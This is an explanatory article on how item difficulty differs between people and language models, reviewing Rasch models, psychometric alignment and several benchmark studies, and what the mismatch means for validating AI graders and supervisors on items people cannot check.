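# Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for language models: what the difference means for validating AI supervisors

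## Human difficulty, model difficulty and how each is measured

Developers often use a language model, called an AI supervisor, to grade, judge or check the outputs of other models, for example by marking a short exam answer or picking the better of two summaries. Before people rely on a supervisor, they usually test it on a validation set, a collection of items with trusted answers. An item is one question, task or case to judge, with its own score.

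Trusted answers are easiest to get for items that people can solve, so validation sets tend to fill up with items that people find easy. The supervisor is then used on items that people cannot check. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, treat this mismatch as part of the scalable oversight problem, which is how to give a model a good training signal when it is hard to tell whether its outputs are correct. They note that on sufficiently specialised physics problems, people who have or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% of the items wrong. Passing the easy items is a reason to trust the supervisor on other items only if the items that are hard for it resemble those that are hard for people. Whether success on easy items carries over to hard ones is a separate question.

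Human and model difficulty can differ even on very simple questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of models' answers to sort grade-school science questions into ten equal groups by how hard they were for the models. One third-grade question describes a rolling ball that speeds up because a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. That question was in the hardest group, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, open models from 2024, got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a river dam can do was in the easiest group. These two questions were hand-picked, so they show only that mismatches occur in both directions.

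One reason for such mismatches is that a model's accuracy can depend on features of an item that make no difference to people. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the correct answer was an unlikely number, such as 29, than when it was a likely one, such as 100. People tend to be equally accurate in both cases. Mismatches also occur in supervision itself. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short answers, how well human raters agreed with each other on an item did not reliably predict how well a model agreed with the human marks. The paper's explanation is that people disagree over ambiguous answers and vague rubrics, while models often make errors because of children's spelling and the way their software splits text into pieces. The estimate was very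 uncertain, so a modest link remains possible.

### What "hard for people" can mean

Perceived human difficulty is how hard people say or predict an item is. Researchers usually measure it by asking experts. For *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025), three professors at the University of Groningen estimated what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. They knew the subject and the kind of student, but they had not taught the courses or seen the results. The professors spent an average of two and a quarter hours each on the 112 questions, and one declined to give estimates for 22 of them because of a lack of specific knowledge.

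Measured human difficulty is the share of people in a stated group who get an item wrong. Measuring it requires people from that group to take the test. An item is human-easy in this sense if most of the group answer it correctly.

Experts' predictions of item difficulty can differ greatly from candidates' results. In *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method*, Bourque, Skinner and colleagues (2020) had 49 physicians rate the difficulty and relevance of the 203 multiple-choice items in a Canadian internal medicine exam. A fixed grid turned each pair of ratings into an expected share of correct answers, which the researchers compared with the results of 194 candidates who scored close to the pass mark. The correlation was 0.22 when the raters could see the correct answers and 0.05 when they could not. (A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The raters agreed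 only slightly with one another, and they tended to rate easy items as too hard and hard items as too easy.

That exam is an unfavourable case because between 70% and 100% of the candidates answered most of the items correctly, which leaves little variation to predict, and the raters had only brief training. Bourque and colleagues report an average correlation of around 0.40 in earlier work with the same method. In *Minimum accepted competency examination*, the marks that faculty had set for each item correlated 0.66 and 0.62 with the results of two undergraduate year groups, although on ten items at least one group of examinees scored more than two standard deviations below the faculty's mark. In *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, a panel's labels of easy, medium and hard matched the real category for 54% of the items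 on a medical progress test, while 34% were easier than the panel expected and 11% were harder. The average difficulty still rose from the "easy" to the "hard" group, which suggests that expert labels are informative about a batch of items but unreliable for any single item.

It also matters which group human difficulty is measured in, because there is no single human ranking of items to compare with a model's. The examinees in *Minimum accepted competency examination* came from three cohorts at different stages of training, and the items' difficulty rankings in these cohorts correlated between 0.66 and 0.80.

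Many studies of language models have neither ratings nor results and use stand-ins, features that come with the dataset or that anyone can count. Hase and colleagues assembled an unusually full set:

- the school grade or education level at which people can typically answer the question
- an expert's rating on a short scale
- the cognitive skill the question calls for, from remembering to evaluating
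- the length of the question in words
- the length of the answer in characters
- the number of reasoning steps in a human solution.

Strictly, the expert rating measures perceived difficulty and the other five measures are proxies. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between these measures. Yet Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model, became less accurate as nearly every measure rose, so each seems to capture part of what makes an item hard for a model.

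### Why results on different measures do not line up

If a study finds that school grade barely correlates with language models' errors, people and models may find different things hard, or school grade may be a poor measure of what people find hard. The correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bourque and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.40 between expert ratings and measured human difficulty. If a model's item difficulties matched people's measured difficulties perfectly, such ratings would still correlate only 0.40 with the model's difficulties, and a careless reader would attribute the shortfall to the model. Stand-ins for measured human difficulty can also make people and models seem to agree more than they do. A long worked answer may give a model more chances to make a mistake whether or not people struggle with the item. If answer length stood in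 for human difficulty, its correlation with model difficulty would then look like agreement between people and models.

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on easy items prepares it for hard ones. Kordi and colleagues compared five earlier studies of that question, of which two used only human measures of difficulty, one used only model measures, and two used both. They suspect that the studies' conclusions conflict partly because of reliance on human judgements of difficulty. They cannot confirm this from the comparison, because the studies also used different training methods.

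In competition mathematics, the AoPS standard, named after the Art of Problem Solving community, grades problems by how hard they are for people. *RIDE* (2025) grouped the answers of 35 models to 2,000 questions by AoPS level and found that the levels deviated from the models' error rates. This result compares a human rating scale with measured model difficulty, so it has the ambiguity just described.

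### The Rasch model

Counting wrong answers has a weakness of its own, which is that the count depends on who sat the test. An item that 88% of a strong class and 50% of a weaker class answer correctly has two different difficulties on a simple count. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that deals with this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. The simplest member is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

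P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the gap is 0 and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the item's difficulty is 2 units above the test taker's ability, the chance drops to 12%. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At a gap of 2, the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. In the example of the two classes, a single item difficulty of 0 accounts for both results if everyone in the strong class has ability 2 and everyone in the weaker class has ability 0.

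To fit the model, a researcher starts with a table that has one row per test taker and one column per item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and the researcher has to choose it, for example by setting the average item difficulty to zero.

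Larger IRT models add parameters. One lets some items separate strong from weak test takers more sharply than others. Another sets a minimum chance of success from guessing, which seems natural for multiple-choice items, where a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Kordi and colleagues tried several of these models on language models' answers and went back to the Rasch model. The fit with four parameters per item placed questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, and a guessing parameter led it to treat correct answers to some easy questions as lucky guesses and rate those questions as hard. He-Yueya and colleagues also chose the Rasch model, because it fitted their main dataset best.

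Saturated items, which nearly all test takers get right, are a harder problem because they barely distinguish between them. If everyone gets an item right, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the fit to the response data, so any finite estimate depends on the researcher's prior assumptions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same problem in pools of simulated examinees, where difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy items, when the examinees' abilities vary too little. Items that are easy for people are likely to be saturated in a pool of capable models, and if they are, the fit cannot rank them by difficulty.

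### Language models as test takers

The formula can also be applied to language models. Kordi and colleagues filled the rows of the table with models, using public results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a site that ran many open models on the same benchmarks. Each dataset had between 4,354 and 5,870 models. Model difficulty is then either the share of a stated group of models that get the item wrong or the difficulty value estimated by fitting the formula to the models' results.

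Difficulty has to be interpreted differently for models, because a school cohort exists independently of the research, while a pool of models is whatever a researcher could collect or build. In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021), Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues varied the architecture, size and training data to build 240 models, and treated each one as a separate "individual". He-Yueya and colleagues got 150 sets of answers from ten open models by running each one 15 times with different randomness settings. Runs of the same model share the same training, so they are a much weaker substitute for 150 different pupils.

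Fitted difficulties depend on the size and variety of the model pool. When *RIDE* fitted difficulties to 11 models from the Qwen family alone, the values correlated poorly even with the error rates of the full pool. The fits of Kordi and colleagues, which used thousands of models, were far more stable. Random subsets of a quarter of the models reproduced the full ranking almost exactly, with Spearman correlations (which compare rankings, from -1 to 1) of at least 0.998. Newer Qwen3 models not used in the fit also did worse on the groups of items with higher fitted difficulty. The subset result rules out sampling noise within that pool, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking holds for a supervisor that differs from the pool in strength or training.

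For an AI supervisor, the relevant measure is the model's own error rate when it answers as accurately as it can. Two other uses of language models look similar but measure something else. In the first, a model predicts how hard an item will be for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) distinguishes this role, the model as an observer of other people's difficulty, from the model as an actor that gets items right or wrong. In the second, a model plays the part of a human respondent. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model filled in a questionnaire several times for each of 200 invented personas. Its answers for a given persona varied only about a third as much as a Rasch model calibrated on people predicted.

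### Differential item functioning

The Rasch model assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone who answers it. He-Yueya and colleagues illustrate how this assumption can fail, using the example of a mathematics test taken by both native English speakers and English learners. A wordy problem may be harder for the learners than their mathematical ability would suggest. Test designers say that an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability.

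If an item has difficulty 0 for people and 2 for language models, on a scale shared with the other items, a person with ability 1 has a 73% chance of getting it right and a model with the same ability has a 27% chance. A general difference in skill does not count as DIF. If every item were 2 logits easier for models than for people, the models' estimated ability would be 2 logits higher and no item would show DIF. DIF concerns the order and spacing of item difficulties, so a model can outscore people on a test while particular items remain disproportionately hard for it.

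The questionnaire study measured a difference between human and model difficulty, although its items ask for self-reports and have no right answer. Relative to the other items, two items about scanning for malware were 1.8 logits harder for the simulating model than for people. On a right-or-wrong item, a shift of that size would cut a 50% chance of success to 14%.

Exam designers remove items with differential item functioning (DIF) to make an exam fair, but those items are worth keeping when the goal is to learn where an AI supervisor will fail, because they are the ones on which predictions based on human experience are wrong.

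### Psychometric alignment

He-Yueya and colleagues used the assumption of stable difficulties to build a measure of how closely item difficulties agree between two groups. People and language models answer the same items, and the researcher fits one Rasch model to the people's answers and another to the language models' answers, giving two difficulty values for each item. The measure, called psychometric alignment, is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values. Because a correlation ignores a constant shift, one group can be far abler than the other and still align perfectly with it.

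They tested the measure on simulated data, where the true difficulties are known. They drew difficulties for 50 items, generated answers from two artificial groups with the Rasch formula, and in some conditions swapped item difficulties for one group to create DIF. Then they fitted each group separately and correlated the results. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions with groups of equal ability.

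| Items with DIF, out of 50 | Alignment with 200 test takers per group | Alignment with 150 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.814 | 0.784 |
| 50 | 0.372 | 0.288 |

With no DIF items, the correlation stayed at about 0.95 even when the two groups had quite different abilities, as it should. It fell short of 1 only because both sets of difficulties are estimates. When 10 of the 50 items had a different difficulty for one of the groups, the correlation was still 0.81. This matters for anyone who plans to rely on human-easy items, because a high correlation is possible even when people's sense of difficulty is no guide on a sizeable minority of items. The correlation stayed above zero even when all 50 items had DIF, so a value near 0.4 is weak evidence of shared difficulty.

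A second demonstration shows why total scores are a poor substitute. He-Yueya and colleagues took real pupils' answers to mathematics questions from the teaching platform Eedi and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same total, so the distribution of scores did not change. But the item difficulties in the two versions were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, and some questions that were easy for the real pupils were hard for the shuffled ones. This is expected, because shuffling removes any link between a question and the chance of answering it correctly. It shows that a model can score exactly as well as people on a test while getting entirely different items wrong. How far real models do this has to be measured, and He-Yueya and colleagues found substantial misalignment in mathematics.

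Laverghetta and colleagues had made much the same calculation three years earlier, with 27 people and language models that are now very old. Their items tested whether one sentence follows from another, in seven categories of 15 items each. For the transformer models, the architecture behind today's systems, the correlation between the models' Rasch difficulties and people's ranged from 0.88 on word meaning to 0.08 on negation. The correlation also depended on the method of calculation. On items about propositional structure, such as "and", "or" and "not", the Spearman correlation of the proportions of correct answers was 0.93, while the Pearson correlation of the fitted difficulties was 0.61.

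The negation items were easy for people, who averaged above 90%, and hard for the models, which averaged 55%. Laverghetta and colleagues attribute the low correlation partly to how little people's answers varied on these items. A set made up only of items that people find easy will have the same lack of variation, so anyone using it to validate a supervisor cannot tell from people's results whether the model's difficulties follow theirs.

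## Six benchmarks scored by thousands of language models

Laverghetta and colleagues compared people and language models on seven small sets of items. Kordi and colleagues used far more items and language models, but no human test takers. They fitted a separate Rasch model to the Open LLM Leaderboard's results on each of six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grade-school science, multiple choice | 1,170 | 5,611 |
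| BBH | varied reasoning tasks that are hard for language models | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | grade-school arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic subjects, multiple choice | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | competition mathematics, only the hardest of five levels | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 |

Because the fits are separate, difficulty values can be compared only within a benchmark. A difficulty of 1 on ARC does not mean the same as a difficulty of 1 on MATH. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark's questions into the ten equal groups, mainly for experiments that trained a model on one group and tested it on the others.

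The Qwen3 check used two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest of the ten groups to the hardest, so the difficulties carry over to at least some models that weren't used to estimate them. But the check uses group averages, and the average for an ARC group, which contains 117 questions, can be high even if a fair number of them are hard for Qwen3. Both models also come from the same developer, whose earlier models were on the leaderboard.

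### Correlations with human-based measures

Kordi and colleagues compared the fitted difficulties with the human-based measures available for each dataset. Every dataset had question length and answer length. GSM8K and MATH had the number of reasoning steps, and ARC, MMLU-Pro and MuSR had an education level. ARC also had the expert ratings and cognitive-skill labels that Hase and colleagues used, and a four-level "depth of knowledge" scale that runs from simple recall to extended thinking. For this comparison, Kordi and colleagues added two smaller benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and GPQA-Extended, which has graduate-level science questions.

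Most of the Spearman correlations were between -0.3 and 0.3. The table lists the three highest and the negative ones that the paper singles out.

| Human-based measure | Benchmark | Correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | -0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | -0.13 |
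| Answer length | IFEval | -0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | -0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | -0.28 |

Answer length has both the highest and the lowest correlation in the table, perhaps partly because it measures different things in different benchmarks. The recorded answer in MATH is a full worked solution, while in MMLU-Pro it is one of up to ten options, and a short option there is often a number that the model has to calculate. In MATH, length correlates 0.56 with model difficulty but the number of steps hardly correlates at all, even though a solution with more steps ought to be longer. At least one of the two must be a poor measure of how much work a problem takes. The 0.56 also needs some caution, because a caption in the paper's appendix contradicts the main text by describing the correlations for answer length as consistently negative.

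On ARC, all the measures had weak positive correlations with model difficulty, while on MMLU-Pro most had no correlation or a negative one. MMLU-Pro's education label only separates high-school from college questions, but that does not by itself explain a correlation near 0. If half the questions had each label, and every college question were harder for models than every high-school question, the correlation would be about 0.87.

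Kordi and colleagues plotted each question's human-based level against its model difficulty, and the questions at any one level were spread roughly evenly over the ten groups of model difficulty. If the spread were perfectly even, a tenth of the lowest-grade questions would be in the group that is hardest for models. Someone choosing validation items therefore can't assume that a question from a low school grade will be easy for a model.

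An even spread would also mean that the low-grade questions in a benchmark are as hard for models, on average, as the rest, so a supervisor's score on them would be a fair estimate of its score on the whole benchmark. That estimate would not extend to items people cannot check, because every benchmark question has an answer key.

### Items where the labels and the models disagree

The paper's appendix lists questions whose human label and model difficulty are far apart. One, labelled "high school", asks how many people a polling organisation must survey to get a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of at most 2.5%. It was in the hardest group of MMLU-Pro, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the smallest sufficient sample is 1,537, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. A model or student that does the calculation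 correctly but rounds down will get the question wrong. The label only indicates where the subject is taught, not how many students would answer correctly.

Conversely, some questions at college level or above were in the easiest group for models. One college-level question describes a new enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one reactant to another and asks for the enzyme's class. A person with no biochemistry might guess the answer, "transferase", from the word itself. A GPQA-Extended question labelled "postgraduate" asks for a distinctive feature of high power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of depositing thin films. The correct option mentions short, intense pulses of plasma, so matching "pulses" to "impulse" is enough to find it.

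Without people's answers to these three questions, we cannot tell whether people and models really differ on them or the labels are misleading.

### Whether the low correlations reflect a difference between people and models

Kordi and colleagues conclude from the weak correlations that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. That may well be true, but the result has the ambiguity described earlier, because lengths, grades and ratings are not human error rates. If two of these measures differ on which questions are hard for people, a model's difficulties cannot match both.

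An older study, *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019), did have human errors to compare with. It largely began the practice of fitting IRT to the answers of many neural networks, after a smaller attempt by other researchers in 2016. For each of two tasks, judging how two sentences relate and judging whether a film review is positive, Lalor, Wu and Yu trained 1,000 small networks and compared the fitted item difficulties with those from 1,000 crowd workers. The Spearman correlations, including those for a second, more complex type of network, ranged from 0.33 to 0.50, against about 0.99 between two halves of the crowd. Item difficulty therefore differs between people and networks, but by less than most of the correlations with grades and lengths would suggest.

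The choice of questions can also lower a correlation. The leaderboard uses only the hardest of MATH's five levels, so its problems vary much less in difficulty for people than those in the full dataset. Even if competition problems that are hard for people were broadly the ones that are hard for models, the correlation would be weaker within this one level than across all five.

Many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so thousands of entries do not amount to thousands of independent test takers. If 1,500 of 5,000 entries descend from one base model that has learned a false fact, that one mistake could raise the error rate on a question about the fact by 30 percentage points. Shared ancestry also makes the near-perfect agreement between random subsets less impressive, because a random quarter of the leaderboard contains the same families in about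 the same proportions. A tougher test would leave out a whole family, refit the difficulties and see whether they predict that family's errors.

Finally, a question with a wrong answer key looks very hard for models, since the better a model is, the more reliably it gets marked wrong. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest groups by hand and found no systematic errors in the keys. In the hardest group of GSM8K they found five wrong keys, less than 4% of the group. That is too few to explain the overall ranking, but wrong keys could still explain some of the mismatches, because they can make nearly all models appear to fail a question that people find easy. If the group contained 20 questions that people find easy, and all five wrong keys were among them, they would account for a quarter of the apparent mismatches. Anyone using a single item, such as the rolling-ball question,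 as evidence of a strange weakness in models should check its key first.

These objections weaken the conclusion about people more than the practical one about labels. Someone who picks validation items by school grade or question length still has little idea how hard they will be for a model. The fitted difficulties are a better guide, as long as the model resembles those on the leaderboard. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could shift as models become more capable. Many of the ARC and GSM8K questions that separated the leaderboard's models are probably easy for a strong current supervisor. If so, their difficulty ranking has little to do with the errors it still makes.

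### A benchmark whose model difficulties match human judgments

An earlier project used the same kind of data and reported good agreement with people. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, gave difficulty scores from 0 to 1 to the items of six datasets. Three of the datasets have scores based on human results:

- For problems from American school mathematics competitions, the organisers publish results that give the share of participants who solved each one. The researchers fitted an IRT model with a guessing parameter to these shares.
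- For programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and chess puzzles from Lichess, they used Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players. It treats every attempt as a game between a person and a problem, so a problem that defeats strong solvers gets a high rating.

The other three datasets were GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, which tests common sense about everyday situations. They had no human results, so Ding and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from models' answers on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

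They then compared these model-based difficulties with the judgments of 50 undergraduate and graduate students. Each student saw ten pairs of questions from each dataset and chose the question in each pair that they thought would be harder for an average high-school graduate. Five students judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human opinion. In one GSM8K pair, the first question asks how many marbles someone has after adding 20 to five boxes of 50. The second requires working backwards through a chain of people giving away stickers. All five students thought the sticker question was harder, and its fitted difficulty was 0.76, compared with 0.19 for the marble question.

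The fitted difficulties agreed with the majority on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that a large collection of language models can stand in for a human crowd on some tasks.

However, the researchers had chosen the models to match the human judgments. For each dataset, they searched for a subset of models whose average accuracy ranked the questions as closely as possible to the way people did. The search was greedy, meaning it built the subset step by step and took the best available option each time. With thousands of models and only about 100 pairs per dataset, such a search can match some of the judgments by luck, and the researchers don't describe holding back separate pairs for the final comparison. The 94% therefore measures how well models selected for agreement can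 match people's judgments, and models in general could do much worse. Even after the search, the models disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs from ARC and Winogrande.

The selection of pairs also favoured agreement. The two questions in a pair had to differ by more than 0.1 in the leaderboard models' average accuracy, and the researchers ignored pairs whose fitted difficulties were too close to separate reliably. The survey measured perceived difficulty, since its instructions told the students that they did not need to solve the problems and could go by intuition if unsure. Several students reported that the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to compare.

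Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rate 2,000 pairs per dataset, and they did not use these ratings to choose the models. The fitted difficulties matched GPT-4 Turbo's ratings on only 62% of the ARC pairs and 60% of the Winogrande pairs. The researchers explain the drop by saying that GPT-4 is a poor substitute for human judges. One would also expect a drop if the search had fitted the model pool to the quirks of one set of human opinions, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

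Although the two projects use different methods, the human-based measures in both follow model difficulty better on GSM8K than on ARC. Ding and colleagues suggest that people can see roughly how much reasoning an arithmetic problem needs, but that this is harder to judge for questions about science or everyday life. The correlation of 0.49 between the number of reasoning steps and model difficulty on GSM8K fits that explanation. For arithmetic word problems, a person's impression of difficulty is probably a fair guide to how hard a problem was for the leaderboard's models.

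The leaderboard's scoring method may add to the mismatch on ARC. Ding and colleagues explain that they could not test proprietary models on ARC or Winogrande because both require the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. A model that gets an ARC question wrong under this scoring might get it right if it could reason in writing first, as an AI supervisor usually can.

The strongest evidence of agreement in *Easy2Hard-Bench* comes from the three datasets with human results, which did not involve the greedy search. Ding and colleagues tested six language models on them, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Accuracy generally fell as human-based difficulty rose, although Claude 3 Opus's accuracy went up again on some of the harder chess puzzles. The mathematics problems range from how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes to olympiad-style combinatorics,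 a much wider span than the single level of MATH on the leaderboard. Over such a range, problems that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models. This supports using human results to predict average accuracy, but individual problems can still be easy for people and hard for a model.

### Reading difficulty from inside a model

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used the difficulty labels in *Easy2Hard-Bench* to test whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a problem, contain information about the problem's difficulty. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations with the weights chosen to predict a label, in this case the difficulty score. For each dataset, they used 500 problems, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and rotated the split five times.

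Across 60 models, the best probe reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on the competition mathematics problems, whose labels come from human success rates. On GSM8K, whose labels come from language models' answers, the best probe reached 0.58. Even the lowest score on the competition problems, 0.82 from a model with half a billion parameters, was well above the highest score on GSM8K. The best probe reached 0.81 on Codeforces problems, which also have human-based labels. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty well but are poor at predicting which problems are hard for other models.

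The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two sets differ in their problems as well as in the source of their labels. The competition problems come from contests at very different levels, so a probe could do well by recognising each contest's style or topic, whereas GSM8K problems are all much alike. The GSM8K labels are also noisier. Scores run from 0 to 1, and in Ding and colleagues' examples their uncertainty is between 0.02 and 0.09 for competition problems but between 0.10 and 0.33 for GSM8K problems. No probe can predict noise, so the GSM8K correlation would be lower even if models represented both kinds of difficulty equally well. The greedy search also means that the GSM8K labels don't measure only model difficulty. A fair test would use human-based and model-based labels for the same problems.

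The main limit for supervision is that predicting a problem's difficulty is separate from answering it correctly. A supervisor could contain an accurate estimate of how many students would fail each problem and still make mistakes on problems that students find easy. To find out whether the internal estimate helps, researchers would have to compare it with the same model's errors, item by item.

Lugoloobi and Russell did find that shifting a model's activations along the probe's direction affects its answers. When they shifted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, towards "easy", its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose at every level of predicted difficulty. In the example they show, the unshifted model repeated one word until it reached its output limit, while the shifted model wrote some code and got the right answer. The gain may come largely from breaking such loops, which has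 little to do with how hard the problems are for people.

They also tracked the probes while training the same model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model's accuracy on those 500 problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human-based difficulty held steady or improved, while those for GSM8K lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that difficulty estimates based on models' performance become misaligned as models improve. That would be a reason to refit them for each new generation of supervisors. But the evidence is one training run of one small model, and the comparison has the same mismatch between the two sets of problems.

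## Exams with difficulty measured on real students

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* used four exams with difficulty values based on students' results. These values are more direct evidence of how hard an item is for people than text length, school grade or student votes.

| Exam | Items | Measure of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE, the licensing exam for doctors in the United States | 667 | results of over 300 medical students per item, on a continuous scale |
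| Cambridge reading tests for learners of English | 793 | IRT difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 to 100 |
| SAT reading and writing, part of a US college admission test | 1,338 | easy, medium or hard |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | easy, medium or hard |

The researchers gave these items to 21 language models, from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025. The models answered without seeing the key, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the results to estimate how difficult each item was for the language models. The Spearman correlations between these estimates and the items' difficulty for students were low, between 0.13 and 0.39.

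A correlation doesn't show whether the items that students and models disagree on are harder for the students or for the models, so the researchers added two measures. The "savant rate" is the share of the hardest third of items, as ranked by student difficulty, that over 90% of the models (at least 19 of the 21) solve. The "brittleness rate" is the share of the easiest third that fewer than half of the models solve.

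| Exam | Correlation with human difficulty | Share of all items that 90% of models solve | Savant rate | Brittleness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.134 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.309 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.304 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.386 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Many items on these exams that are hard for students are trivial for models, but hardly any that are easy for students are too hard for most models. The 0.4% for Cambridge reading is about one item, and the 1.3% for SAT mathematics is about six.

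That conclusion applies to the pool of models, not to every model in it. An easy item counts as a failure only if at least 11 of the 21 models get it wrong, so the brittleness rate excludes an item that ten models get wrong. A single weak model can also fail many easy items without affecting the rate. Llama-2-7B got 23% of the SAT mathematics items right, so even if all its correct answers were in the easiest third, it missed almost a third of that group.

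A high savant rate also doesn't mean that models find items hard in a different order from students, because a large gap in ability is enough to produce a high rate. Suppose an item's difficulty is 1.5 logits above the average student's ability, which gives that student an 18% chance of getting it right. A model that is 4.5 logits abler than the student has a 95% chance, even if the item is equally difficult for both. Strong models do have a large lead on school tests. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites earlier work in which they scored between the 95th and 99th percentile of American pupils in mathematics and reading. Only items that students find easy and models get wrong would show that the order is reversed, and the four exams contain almost none.

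### Why the correlations are so low

Correlations could be as low as 0.13 even if the disagreements ran almost wholly one way, largely because most of the models got most of the items right. Averaged over the 21 models, accuracy was 89% on the USMLE and between 76% and 83% on the other three exams.

When every test taker answers every item, the Rasch difficulty of an item depends only on how many of them got it right. With 21 models, that number ranges from 0 to 21, so the fit can produce at most 22 different difficulties. On the USMLE, about 504 of the 667 items were saturated, meaning that 19, 20 or 21 models got them right. These items therefore share just three difficulty values, while the students' results rank them on a continuous scale.

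But ties alone can't explain the result. If all the saturated USMLE items had been tied at a single value and everything else had matched the students' order perfectly, the correlation would still have been about 0.75. The SAT's three-level labels matter even less. Three equally large levels that agreed perfectly with a continuous ranking would give a correlation of 0.94, although the labels also hide any differences within a level.

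Noise probably matters more than ties. Whether a saturated item has 19 or 21 correct answers depends on one or two mistakes, often by the weakest models. Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and o4-mini gave a third of all wrong answers on the USMLE. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 78%, well below the 87% of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it beat easily on the other three exams. A problem with the format of its answers seems a more likely cause than ignorance of medicine. If so, its mistakes would be spread over the items regardless of difficulty.

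A high success rate can weaken the correlation between two sets of item difficulties, even when both come from people. He-Yueya and colleagues compared random samples from the same human population, which gives a ceiling for any comparison with models. For mathematics questions from Eedi, the item difficulties of two samples of 150 pupils correlated at 0.93. For vocabulary from the language app Duolingo, where users got over 87% of the answers right, the correlation was only 0.74, even with samples of 500. Difficulties measured on 21 language models with a similar success rate would be much noisier than those measured on 500 people.

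The share of saturated items, those that nearly all models solve, gives a cruder but more robust comparison. Assuming that exactly a third of each exam's items count as hardest for students, the published figures imply that 78% of the other USMLE items are saturated, compared with 70% of the hardest third, so students' results are little help in predicting which items are saturated. On the other three exams, items outside the hardest third are about twice as likely to be saturated as those in it (66% against 32% for SAT mathematics). Human difficulty is therefore a better guide to model difficulty on these three exams than the correlations suggest.

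### Exposure to exam items in training

Models could also do well on hard exam items because they saw them during training. A model that has memorised an answer can give it however few students knew it, which would raise the savant rate and make the items vary less in difficulty for models. Memorisation could also lower the brittleness rate, by letting a model answer easy items when it would fail new ones of the same kind. The near absence of failures on easy items is therefore less reassuring if models commonly saw the exam items during training.

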